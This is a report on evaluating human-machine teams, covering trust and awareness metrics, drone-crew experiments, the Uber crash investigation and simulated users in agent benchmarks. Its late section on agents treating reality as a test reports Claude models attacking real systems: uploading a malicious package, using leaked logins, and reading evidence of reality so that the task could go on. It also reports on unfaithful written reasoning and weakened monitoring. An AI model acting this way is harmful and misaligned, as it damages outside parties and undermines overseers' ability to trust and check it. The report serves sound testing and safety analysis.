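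*Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) reports that programmes commonly require a system to maintain or improve situation awareness, but that operational testers have no single standard method for measuring it. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance, so a good awareness score does not guarantee good results.

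The person and the machine must each be well informed, and they must also agree on the facts that matter. Porter and colleagues suggest comparing their pictures of the situation at the same moment, giving more weight to facts that matter more for the decision. Suppose a robot and its operator agree on nine facts out of ten but disagree about which bridge is open. A plain count gives 90 per cent agreement. If the bridge counts 20 times as much as each other fact, agreement is 9/29, or 31 per cent. The weighted figure is a better warning of trouble, but somebody has to choose and justify the weights.

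IDA researchers developed the Trust of Automated Systems Test to measure operators' trust in a system. Operators rate how strongly they agree with nine statements. Some are about whether they understand the system, including its limits, and the rest are about whether it performs well and whether they feel comfortable relying on it. The questionnaire is quick, and separate scores for understanding and performance can reveal an operator who likes a machine without knowing what it does. But it measures how well operators think they understand the system, and they may be wrong. One overall rating also doesn't show how trust differs between conditions, such as clear weather and fog.

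Porter and colleagues recommend measuring trust for each task and condition, and finding out whether operators would rely on the machine if they had a choice. Most test plans require them to use it, but in service, soldiers leave some equipment behind or switch it off, even when the concept of operations calls for it. The supply robot's testers could let operators choose between its route and their own on 20 clear days and 20 foggy ones. If operators took the robot's route on 18 of the 20 days in each condition, even though the robot was far less reliable in fog, their reliance would be poorly calibrated regardless of their questionnaire answers. The drawback of letting operators choose is that some planned combinations of conditions may never occur, leaving gaps in the data.

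The Department of Defense considers its own measures for these teams immature and wants testers to go beyond questionnaires. It warns that traditional measures such as reaction time and accuracy may miss much of what people contribute in a complex operation. It also criticises current metrics for relying on single-use test cases that do not treat people and machines as partners. Its guidebook does recommend measuring situation awareness, communication and clarity about roles. These measures are based on the assumption that people respond fairly predictably, which the Department concedes may not be true under stress.

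### A software pilot in a three-member crew

The most thorough attempt to apply such measures to an active agent is a series of experiments with simulated drone crews. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes a crew of three who photograph targets. The navigator plans the route and passes on any speed and altitude limits. The pilot flies the drone. The photographer operates the camera and agrees on a suitable speed and altitude with the pilot. They communicate only by text chat.

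Each photograph requires three exchanges, ideally in a fixed order: the navigator gives information about the target, the pilot and photographer negotiate, and the photographer reports whether the picture is good. If *I*, *N* and *F* are the times of information, negotiation and feedback, the coordination score is:

*κ* = (*F* − *I*) / (*F* − *N*)

Suppose the information comes at 0 seconds, the negotiation at 60 and the feedback at 90. Then *κ* = 90/30 = 3. If the pilot and photographer instead negotiate at 20 seconds, before the navigator's information arrives at 40, and feedback still comes at 90, then *κ* = 50/70, or about 0.7. As long as feedback comes last, a score above 1 means information came before negotiation. The score doesn't measure speed, because doubling all three times leaves it unchanged.

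In the main experiment, later published in a journal as *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018), 30 crews each flew five missions of up to 40 minutes. Ten crews had a software pilot, built on a computer model of human thinking, that interpreted and wrote chat messages, flew the drone and decided when to communicate. Ten had a novice human pilot. In the other ten, the pilot was a member of the research team who followed a script to ask for and pass on information at the right moments. The other crew members were students.

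| Average result | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team score, starting from 1,000 | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score, starting from 1,000 | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target, starting from 1,000 | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork, 1 to 5 | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates sent within the team | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

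Crews with the software pilot did about as well on team score as those with a novice; the difference between 293 and 249 was not statistically significant. But the software scored significantly worse as a pilot, and its crews took longer to get each photograph. A tester who looked only at mission outcomes might have concluded that the software was as good as a beginner. The human members may have made up for some of its weaknesses, although these scores cannot establish that.

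In 120 test runs with simple scripted partners, before it worked with people, the software pilot averaged 889, higher than even the expert pilot in the table. With human partners, its score fell to 608. The comparison is loose because the researchers also rebuilt the task software during the project. The 608 may also be too high. In four of its 50 missions, the software pilot stopped interacting with the crew because of technical faults, and the researchers replaced those scores with statistical estimates. That is reasonable for a study of coordination, but a tester deciding whether to field the system would have to count the breakdowns.

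The message logs help explain the poor efficiency. Crews with the software pilot sent the fewest status updates and repeated their requests most often. In the other crews, enquiries about teammates' status fell over the missions, from 14.2 to 7.4 with a novice pilot, which suggests that members had learned to supply information before anyone needed it. With the software pilot, the number stayed between five and six. Cooke and colleagues conclude that these crews relied more on asking for information than on volunteering it. But they made fewer enquiries than crews with a novice pilot, so the conclusion rests mainly on the low number of updates and the repeated requests.

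The researchers measured situation awareness by what the crews did, without asking them questions. They introduced "roadblocks", such as a new target mid-mission, and recorded whether the team dealt with each one. The odds of success were about four times as high with an expert pilot as with a novice, and about seven times as high as with the software. The difference between the novice and the software was not significant. Roadblocks appeared when the drone reached certain positions, so crews that made less progress met fewer of them, and the groups were not tested on quite the same roadblocks.

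The results also depended on human judgement, which was more consistent when observers sorted messages into concrete categories than when they judged the general quality of teamwork. Two observers independently rated teamwork at each target, and their agreement was only fair, at 0.36 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement was 0.77 when they classified messages into types such as status updates and repeated requests.

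Later analyses measured the rhythm of communication by recording who sent messages each minute and how often the same pattern recurred. Crews with the software pilot were rigid, novice crews were erratic, and crews with the expert were in between and did best. Grimm, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*, instead measured entropy, which is higher when a team reorganises how it communicates. Crews with the software pilot reorganised less and adapted less well to roadblocks. Rhythm scores need careful interpretation, because part of the rigidity came from stretches when all three members were silent, which is a very predictable pattern.

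Ratings of workload and satisfaction can favor the less efficient team, as an earlier experiment in the series shows. All the pilots were human, but the researchers told half the crews that their pilot was synthetic. Those crews gave the pilot more suggestions, reported less workload in later missions and were more eager to work with the same pilot again. Yet they took longer over each target, and *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors* (2018) concludes that the belief alone made it harder for them to plan and anticipate what their teammates needed.

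*Who/What is My Teammate?* (2021) found that people in mixed human-machine teams rated their team's shared thinking 58 per cent lower than people in all-human teams did, even though mixed teams could perform better in some applications. Testers should therefore report both ratings and results, and not substitute one for the other.

These results apply to an agent that struggled with abbreviations and spelling mistakes, so the researchers gave participants templates for their messages. The software would probably have read "haere" as "here" instead of as the waypoint "H-area". Current language models handle such errors easily. But understanding a message is a different skill from anticipating that the photographer will need an altitude in 30 seconds, and judging by the message logs, the agent's weak point seems to have been anticipation.

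### Tracing a missed threat

When a measure shows that a team has failed, testers still have to find out where the failure occurred. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a radar that looks for ground targets and software that alerts, or cues, an operator when it finds one. The operator keeps missing a certain type of threat. There are at least five possible explanations, which all look the same from outside: the radar did not detect the threat, the software misclassified it, the software judged that no cue was necessary, the software chose a poor cue, or the operator overlooked a good one.

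Testers can separate them by following the threat through the system and comparing the record at each step with what should have happened:

| Explanations to separate | Records needed | How to tell them apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radar missed it, or software misclassified it | Raw radar detections, and the threat's true position from an independent tracker | With no detection at the true position, the radar missed it. With a detection and a wrong label, the software misclassified it. |
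| Software misclassified it, or judged a cue unnecessary | The label, and the decision whether to cue | A wrong label is a classification error. A correct label followed by a decision not to cue is a reasoning error. |
| Software judged a cue unnecessary, or chose a poor one | The decision whether to cue, and the cue selected | Either the software decided against a cue, or it decided to give one that was late, faint or ambiguous. |
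| Poor cue, or operator overlooked a good one | Recordings of the display and sound, the operator's eye movements, and other operators' responses | If most operators miss the same cue under the same workload, the cue is poor. If nearly all notice it, testers should examine this operator's attention, workload and training. |

Eye movements show where the operator looked, but not whether they understood what they saw. A short question after the run may help, although the operator may have learned the answer by then.

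The earliest error in the chain may not be the only one. Suppose the software labelled a missile launcher as a lorry and then gave no cue. Correcting the label might not help, because the software might have given no cue even with the right label. Testers can check this by replaying the recorded run with the correct label and observing the later stages. They can then test in a simulator whether operators respond to a good cue.

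Once testers know which stage failed, they still need to find out why. A classification error may come from a bug, an unsuitable algorithm or gaps in the training data. In an example from Sparrow and colleagues, an image classifier whose only training pictures of cats show house cats and tigers will probably do badly on cougars, even though its design and code are correct. The software's internal model of the world may also be accurate but incomplete. A vehicle that measures only the grip of its wheels might brake poorly on ice because it has no temperature reading. Knowing that it has been raining for half an hour is also more useful to the vehicle than knowing that it rained at some point in the past week.

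Engineers can fully fix only some shortcomings. The radar identifies moving objects by the change in frequency of their echoes, so it should easily pick out fast targets from the background. If it doesn't, something is broken and can be repaired. Slow targets are harder to tell from things moving in the wind, and raising the detection threshold reduces false alarms but misses more threats. Any radar that fits on the vehicle may be unable to distinguish some stationary targets from their surroundings.

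The right threshold depends on the operator as well as the radar. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a low threshold produces 20 cues an hour and catches every threat, while a high one produces four cues an hour and misses one threat in ten. If operators given 20 cues an hour, nearly all false, ignore a quarter of the real ones, the team responds to 75% of threats. The high threshold is then better if operators respond to more than five-sixths of its real cues (0.9 × 5/6 = 0.75). To compare the two thresholds, testers need the operators' response rate at each.

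### When both partners follow a sound plan

Sometimes every stage works and the team still fails. Sparrow and colleagues point out that when several joint plans could succeed, the machine may pursue one while the person pursues another. Suppose a supply robot and a squad lose radio contact on the way to a meeting point and find the road blocked. They could meet at either the bridge to the north or the ford to the south, but the robot heads for the bridge because it is closer, while the soldiers head for the ford because it offers more cover.

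A stage-by-stage check finds no fault in the robot, which saw the roadblock, estimated the distances correctly and chose a reasonable route. The soldiers can also defend their decision. To explain the failure, testers need a timestamped record of four things: the robot's plan, the soldiers' plan, and what each expected the other to do. They can get the robot's plan and expectations from its internal log, and the soldiers' from radio recordings or by questioning them during a pause. Comparing these records shows when the plans diverged and whether a message sent before the radio failed could have prevented it. The fix is a shared rule, such as "if contact is lost, go to the nearest crossing", or an earlier exchange of plans, since retraining either side to choose better routes would not help.

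Porter and colleagues note that a machine may leave a necessary task undone because it made a bad decision, or because it assumed that its partner would do it. That assumption may have been reasonable at the time. Testers can tell these two causes apart only if the machine records what it expected its partner to do, along with its own choices.

Changing the partners can reveal how much of a result depends on the combination. Suppose crews A and B each work with machines X and Y:

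| | Machine X | Machine Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crew A | 80 | 70 |
| Crew B | 60 | 75 |

Y's average score across both crews is slightly higher than X's, at 72.5 to 70. But crew A does better with X and crew B does better with Y, so ranking the machines or the crews can't explain the scores. Porter and colleagues recommend designs like this, with partners chosen to vary in traits that might affect teamwork, though they admit that testers often won't know in advance which traits matter. Real trials would also need many crews of each type to distinguish this pattern from chance.

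### Recording what the machine perceived and why it acted

Most of this diagnosis relies on cognitive instrumentation, the recording of what happens inside a machine as it perceives, reasons and chooses, so that testers can see why it acted. At a minimum, the machine has to record its inputs and actions. A human observer's notes cannot replace this record, because two situations the observer would describe as "foggy, light traffic" may differ in thousands of sensor readings, and the machine may respond differently to each.

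Intermediate results make the record much more useful, because they show where an error started. Porter and colleagues argue that engineers should design the recording into the system from the beginning, with a secure way to store the data and deliver them to testers. They also want testers to examine successes, since a good result may have come from an excellent decision or from a mistake that happened to turn out well. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that learns in service, gets stuck on fallen branches and begins to avoid brown surfaces. Outside observers might need many drives to notice the change, whereas a log of how the vehicle rates each surface could reveal it quickly.

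Recording has practical limits and security risks. A machine that logs 200 variables 50 times a second produces 288 million values in an eight-hour day. Sparrow and colleagues warn that limits on space, weight and electrical power will sometimes restrict what a military system can carry. Vendors may treat the internal data as proprietary. An adversary could learn how the machine makes decisions by obtaining the logs, or might corrupt its future training by altering them.

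The logs may also be hard to interpret. A machine's model of the world can be quite unlike a person's, so testers have to translate it before they can compare it with the truth, and they need to know which errors matter for the mission. A large neural network is even harder to interpret because it may have no separate stages to record. Engineers can save the value of every unit in the network, but Porter and colleagues caution that it is unclear which values influenced the result, or how. They therefore favour systems built from modules that pass on results people can read, such as "pedestrian, 40 metres ahead, moving left", even if the inner workings of each module remain opaque.

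Agents built on language models can write out their reasoning in plain English, but this text may not describe what determined the action. In 2025, Anthropic researchers put hints about the answer into questions for two reasoning models. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent. Newer models may do better or worse, so testers cannot assume that an agent's explanation is complete.

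Testers can check a machine's explanation by changing the circumstance it gives as its reason. If a robot's stated reason for avoiding the ridge road is fog, they can rerun the decision without fog. If the robot still avoids the ridge, either fog was not the real reason or another reason was enough on its own, and testers can look for that other reason in further runs. Records of which documents an agent opened, which tools it used and what they returned are more dependable than its explanations, because the surrounding software can log them independently. These records show what information the agent had when it acted, but not how much weight it gave each item.

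Porter and colleagues point out that people also lack full access to the causes of their own decisions, and that the reasons they sincerely give may not be the ones that mattered. Testers should therefore treat an operator's account of a failure as evidence to check against video, control inputs and eye movements, just as they check an agent's account against its logs.

### What the records showed in the Uber crash

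When Sparrow and colleagues listed possible reasons for the fatal Uber crash in 2018, they had only news reports to go on. The US National Transportation Safety Board had the car's internal logs and video of the safety driver. Its final report, from November 2019, makes it possible to check each hypothesis:

| Hypothesis in 2018 | Findings in 2019 |
| --- | --- |
| The software mistook the pedestrian for something harmless, such as a plastic bag | Partly right. She was pushing a bicycle, and the software switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". It never classified her as a pedestrian. |
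| It misjudged where she was in relation to the road | Not the main problem. The important errors were in her predicted path. |
| It predicted that she would be out of the way in time | Right that prediction failed, but wrong about how. The software predicted at various times that she would stay still or continue along the next lane, not that she would cross. |
| It recognised the hazard but left the response to the driver because of false alarms | Partly right. It recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back its response for one second. |

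The errors made one another worse. Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay to keep the car from braking hard for nonexistent hazards, but by the time the delay ended, the car was too close to stop. About 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alarm and began to slow only gently, because its designers had not programmed it to brake as hard as possible when that would make a collision less severe but not prevent it.

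The rest of the explanation came from video recorded inside the car, which showed that the safety driver had been looking at a phone for much of the trip and looked up only about a second before the crash. The Board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the force of the impact. It gave the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors. In 2018, Sparrow and colleagues had suggested that the test plan expected too much of safety drivers.

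Determining the official cause of the collision is different from diagnosing the engineering problems. Investigating only the driver's distraction would have left in place software that discarded a pedestrian's track whenever it reclassified her, while investigating only the software would have left the next driver with the same long, uneventful shifts. Investigators needed both the car's logs and the cabin video because either the car or the driver could have prevented the collision.

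## Can simulated operators and settings replace real ones?

Investigators could reconstruct the Uber crash from records, but nobody could restage it with a real pedestrian and a distracted driver. Real operators are also scarce, slow and expensive. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) expected people to need 35 to 40 minutes for four customer-service tasks with an AI agent. At that rate, a thousand tasks would take people about 150 hours. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a language model play the customer for about six cents a task.

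Testers try to replace the operator, the machine or the surroundings with something cheaper and safer. A substitute is useful only if the results also hold for the real thing. Researchers have only recently begun to check this for operators simulated by language models.

### Replacing one part at a time

Defence testers classify tests by which parts are real. In a live test, real people operate real equipment. In a virtual test, real people operate simulated equipment, such as a flight simulator. In a constructive test, software simulates both the people and the equipment. Live, virtual and constructive testing connects all three in one exercise. For example, a real supply robot could drive across a training ground while soldiers in a simulator send it messages and software adds simulated vehicles to its sensor data. Testers could put a simulated vehicle in the robot's path a hundred times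 without endangering anyone. But the connections can cause errors. If the network delays a soldier's message to the robot by two seconds, the team may fail for a reason that would not exist in service.

In a Wizard of Oz study, a person secretly plays the machine, so designers can test how people would work with it before it is built. The hidden person has to imitate the machine's limits as well as its abilities, which is difficult. In the drone experiments, crews scored 398 on average when a researcher played the pilot from a script, compared with 293 when the software did. Testers who used the first score to predict the second would have overestimated it by more than a third.

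A surrogate vehicle is a safer, cheaper or already available vehicle that runs the machine's software in place of the real one. A small buggy running the supply robot's software could show whether the software plans sensible routes and warns the soldiers in time, but not whether the real robot can brake on wet grass.

### Where a simulated operator's behaviour comes from

A simulated operator is a computer model that stands in for a human team member. The simplest kind follows written rules, like the approver in the minefield simulations or the nurse in the hospital pump model. Testers can inspect every rule, but the operator does only what its author thought of.

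Other models, like the simulated cook in the Overcooked experiments, learn from recordings of people. They reproduce real habits, including bad ones, but have little data on situations that the recorded people never faced. The recordings also show how people treated the machine they had at the time. If designers change when a robot asks for help, its operators may change their habits in ways the old recordings don't show.

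A language model can answer any message in plain English, needs no recordings of the task, and can play a nervous beginner or an impatient expert on request. Its instructions don't show whether it behaves like a real beginner or expert, so testers have to compare it with people.

### DARPA's simulated rescue teams

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has paid for attempts to simulate whole teams. Its *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* describes a programme to create "digital twins" (simulated teammates with varied personalities and abilities) and have them work with AI agents on realistic tasks. The programme planned to measure how often the teams complete their tasks relative to a baseline, and how well the AI adapts to what its simulated partners do and imply.

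In *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams*, Nguyen, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could produce the conversation of a three-person rescue team. They used five models and three levels of instruction. The first level described the mission and each person's role, the second added chat logs from a real, successful mission, and the third also included that mission's results. They ran each combination 20 times, which produced 300 conversations of 100 turns each.

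All five models were more positive than the real team, and most used more subjective language. GPT-4o-mini came closest to the real tone after seeing the logs. The comparison favoured the models, because two of the three levels of instruction included logs from the mission they were judged against. It also covered only one mission by an above-average team, and the simulated players talked without carrying out a mission. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models drift towards socially acceptable behaviour, which makes difficult personalities hard to simulate. This is a serious gap for testers, who need to know what happens when a team member sulks or ignores messages.

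Later work in the programme gave the simulated people a mission. FAIS Lab's *VirT-Lab Project* (2025) reports about 700 simulated rescues by two digital twins and one AI agent. The AI's reliability and the twins' willingness to trust it strongly influenced how the teams worked and whether they succeeded. *Compound AI for Decision Advantage* (Volkova, Cassani and colleagues, 2025) reports that the twins' ability and team spirit affected mission performance.

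These findings are plausible, but the researchers wrote the traits into the twins' instructions. The results show that the twins respond to those instructions, but they don't show that real soldiers with the same traits would respond as strongly. Simulations can also cover too narrow a range of traits. *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025) describes 20 simulated rescues in which the team members had the average traits of real participants, except for trust, which was high in half of the runs and low in the other half. A team of average people may represent a typical mission, but it leaves out most of the differences between crews that testers need to cover.

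### An agent and a customer who share control

Barres and colleagues measured how agents perform when they have to work through somebody else. Their benchmark, τ²-bench, is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. In its telecom tasks, a customer's phone is not working properly, and the agent has to find the faults and guide the customer through the repair. The agent can change the customer's account, for instance by enabling roaming, but only the customer can change the phone's settings, such as airplane mode. A program then checks whether the phone works.

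Both the phone and the customer are simulated. The researchers combined basic faults into 2,285 tasks and chose 114 of varying difficulty. In solo mode, the agent received a written description of the problem and controlled both the account and the phone. In shared mode, it had to ask the customer to operate the phone. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 34 per cent of tasks in shared mode, 18 percentage points lower than in solo mode. o4-mini succeeded on 42 per cent, a drop of 25 points. The faults were the same in both modes, so the drops came from having to communicate and coordinate with the customer.

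Task length was a difficulty in addition to communication. In shared mode, hardly any task that needed more than seven actions succeeded. As tasks got longer, solo results also fell, and the gap between the modes shrank from 30 or 40 points to less than 20.

Mistakes by the simulated customer may account for part of the loss. Reviewers read 50 telecom conversations and found customer mistakes in eight, including three conversations where the mistakes made the task impossible. At that rate, 6 per cent, such mistakes could explain up to a third of GPT-4.1's 18-point drop, although three cases are too few for a reliable estimate. In the benchmark's retail and airline tasks, the simulated customers had no phone to operate and relied more on written instructions. They made mistakes in 40 per cent of retail conversations and 47 per cent of airline conversations. Limiting what a simulated customer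 can do evidently makes it more dependable, but it may also remove some of what makes real customers hard to help.

The agents generally did better with a simulated office administrator who was used to phones than with a simulated retired librarian who found phones overwhelming. When the simulated customer had no description, the agents did no better than with the librarian, and sometimes did worse. A score therefore depends on which customer the testers simulate. The models date from early 2025, and newer agents may lose less performance, but the benchmark cannot measure how much any agent would lose with a real customer.

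### How simulated users differ from real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares real people with simulated users on an earlier version of this benchmark, in which only the agent can act. The researchers recruited 451 people to play airline and retail customers in 165 tasks, and had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8 per cent of tasks.

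The simulated customers were easier to help. They tended to give all the details at once and rarely complained. Of GPT-4o's messages, 1 per cent were short and 49 per cent were polite. For people, the figures were 29 and 15 per cent. With four models trained specially to imitate users or behave like people, success rates were lower than with human customers. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following instructions rather than to greater realism.

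More capable models were not reliably better simulators, and better instructions are not an easy fix. Zhou and colleagues scored similarity to people from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. In a small trial, they told GPT-5-mini about the known differences and asked it to behave more like a real customer. Some of its behavior became more human-like, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

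Seshadri and colleagues found that tests with simulated customers can underestimate or overestimate an agent's success with real people. They recruited about 40 people in each of eight groups and 22 in a ninth, from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person completed four of 18 retail tasks. The tasks covered six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. On the hardest tasks, where it had always failed in simulation, the agent succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with Americans. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60 per cent, it succeeded 39.0 per cent of the time.

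Chance may explain part of the first error. A task with a true success rate of 20 per cent has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵ = 0.33), so some of the "impossible" tasks probably failed by chance. Chance cannot easily explain the second error, because there is no similar reason to expect tasks chosen at 60 per cent to become so much harder.

To compare groups, the researchers took the difference between real and simulated success at each level, ignored its sign, and averaged the six differences. These are the results for people aged 18 to 34, from the smallest gap to the largest:

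| Group | Average gap from simulated users (points) | Agent's success with real users (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2 |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5 |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7 |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0 |

With about 27 attempts per level in each group, even a perfect simulator would show an average gap of roughly 5 points by chance, so the smaller differences in the table mean little. The difference between the two American dialects is more convincing because it also appeared among older people. Across all ages, the gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A test with simulated customers would not have revealed that the agent also served speakers of African American Vernacular English worse, particularly those aged 55 and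 over. It succeeded in 33.4 per cent of tasks with that older group, compared with 52.1 per cent with Standard American English speakers of the same age.

Simulated users can also mislead developers about why conversations fail. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. The agent was to blame for 49 per cent of the failures with simulated users and 24 per cent of those with people. In 62 per cent of the failures with people, the user was the main source of the trouble. Developers who relied on the simulator would spend their time correcting the agent's actions and might overlook the misunderstandings that make conversations with real customers fail.

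For human-machine teams, the most important question is when people rely on the machine. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared language models with the published results of an experiment on 50 people. Participants saw the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. The openings expressed strong, moderate or weak certainty and covered five topics, which gave 15 average rates of reliance. People relied on the AI in 83 to 90 per cent of cases when it sounded certain and in 6 to 15 per cent when it sounded unsure.

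Some of the simulated users relied on the AI at rates far from those of real people. One never relied on it, while another did so 66 to 93 per cent of the time even when the AI sounded unsure. The closest model missed the human rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points and misjudged the differences between subjects by an average of 8.3 points. Assuming no differences would have given an error of 4.6 points, and repeating the experiment with new people would have given one of about 3.5. Wang and Hu had to reconstruct which wording went with which question, and they tested only open models of modest size, so stronger models may do better.

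All three comparisons used paid volunteers exchanging text in English, and the customers in the first two were role-playing. A soldier who supervises a robot also moves, watches and gets tired, which makes the soldier harder to simulate. Since simulators have trouble imitating even a customer returning a parcel, there is not yet much reason to trust them to imitate the soldier.

### From simulated dogfights to a piloted F-16

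A test needs a realistic setting as well as a realistic partner. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme moved AI agents from simulated air combat to a real fighter in stages. In a simulator, an agent beat a human pilot in all five matches, but The Washington Times (2024) notes that the agent had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe.

DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the move from simulated to real F-16s took less than three years. The live flights used the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory counted 12 AI flights from 1 to 16 December 2022, flown by agents from DARPA's programme and one of the laboratory's own. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that DARPA's programme made 21 flights in total between December 2022 and September 2023, during which the team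 changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft practised defensive manoeuvres first, then offensive ones, and finally flew at each other nose to nose. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take control but never needed to, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force laboratory has disclosed who won.

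The flights showed that learned software could control a real fighter in close combat, which no simulator could have established. They are much weaker evidence of how often it would fail. By the rule of three, even 21 independent flights by one unchanged program, with no takeovers, would only show that the takeover rate was below about 14 per cent, but this program changed by an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight.

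The people in these flights were also opponents or safety pilots, not teammates. The Air Force Test Pilot School studied teamwork separately by measuring whether pilots trusted the agent to fly the dogfight while they managed the wider battle. Defence Connect reports that the school began this work in simulators and planned further trust flights in the X-62A. Starting in simulators makes sense, but pilots there do not risk their lives by trusting the agent.

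### When the agent treats reality as a test

An AI agent may also behave differently if it concludes that nothing is at stake. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. The instructions described a fictional target, asked the model to find a hidden piece of information, and said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet connected.

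Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly described the environment as a simulation in its written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. An unnamed research model eventually realised it was attacking a real system and stopped, but it continued in most replays from earlier points.

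In July, Anthropic first explained the incidents mainly by the models' belief that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in the September assessment. Researchers had replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier part of the run were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue the task.

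The researchers then recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent. In every harmful run, the model had written that something about the situation was fake. Because the situation was in fact fake, the runs cannot show whether the newer models would do the same on a network they took to be real. The rates are probably also inflated, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

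Test results can be biased in either direction when the agent recognises the test. An agent that is careless because it thinks the damage is imaginary looks more dangerous in the test than it would be in service, as long as it recognises that the service is real. An agent that behaves better when it suspects a test looks safer than it is. Anthropic warns that the second problem may grow as models become more capable, but the incidents it describes are evidence of the first.

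Simulated operators make an agent more likely to recognize that it is in a simulation. Anthropic notes that messages from supposed people can reveal a simulation if they read as if a language model wrote them. The long, polite messages of simulated customers could therefore make an agent's task easier and also let it infer that no real person is writing to it.

Testers can vary these clues while keeping the task the same and see whether the agent's actions change. They should not rely on the agent's explanation. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when the program could read the model's reasoning, and about 50 per cent when it could not. Telling an agent that it is isolated does not stop it from affecting real systems, so testers also need to isolate the test physically or in software.

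### Uses that the evidence supports

Simulated operators are useful for finding faults early. They can repeat thousands of conversations overnight after every software change and expose broken tools or an agent that loses track of a simple request. A failure in simulation is a reason to investigate a design rather than reject it, since the agent in the retail study solved nearly a third of the "impossible" tasks with real people.

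The case for using simulated operators to choose between designs is weaker but still reasonable. In the Overcooked experiments, agents trained with a human model beat self-play agents when paired with a simulated partner and, by a smaller margin, when paired with real people. Each of the two customer-service studies tested only one agent with people, so they cannot show whether simulators rank competing agents correctly. One of the models that Wang and Hu tested put the 15 conditions in nearly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.87. But most of that order came from people relying more on confident answers, which testers could have guessed.

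Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Testers should include several agents in the human trial, since the one that ranks first in simulation may not work best with people.

Final estimates of team performance need real operators. It may seem that testers could measure the simulator's error on a few missions and subtract it from the rest. Suppose that simulated crews succeed in 78 per cent of 2,000 missions. Testers repeat 100 of these missions, each with a different real crew. The real crews succeed in 62 of them, where the simulated crews had succeeded in 76. The simulator is 14 points too optimistic, so the corrected estimate is 78 − 14 = 64 per cent. Its margin of error, with 95 per cent confidence, is about:

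1.96 × √[(*d* − 0.14²)/100 + (0.78 × 0.22)/2,000]

Here *d* is the share of the 100 missions in which the real and simulated crews had different results. If *d* is 0.30, the margin is 10.5 points either way. The 100 real missions alone would give a margin of 9.5 points, so adding the 2,000 simulated ones makes the estimate less precise. If *d* is 0.16, the margin falls to 7.6 points, about the same as from 160 real missions. Simulation improves the estimate only when simulated and real crews have the same result on enough of the missions, and testers need real crews to check this.

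The correction is also valid only for crews like those in the sample. If all 100 are young and experienced, it can't be relied on for older or less experienced operators, and the retail study suggests that the error can differ greatly between groups. None of these studies tested whether simulated operators become complacent over a month as people do, or how well they take over when a machine fails after long reliable service. Testers still have to study both with people.

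## How can testers find the situations in which the team fails?

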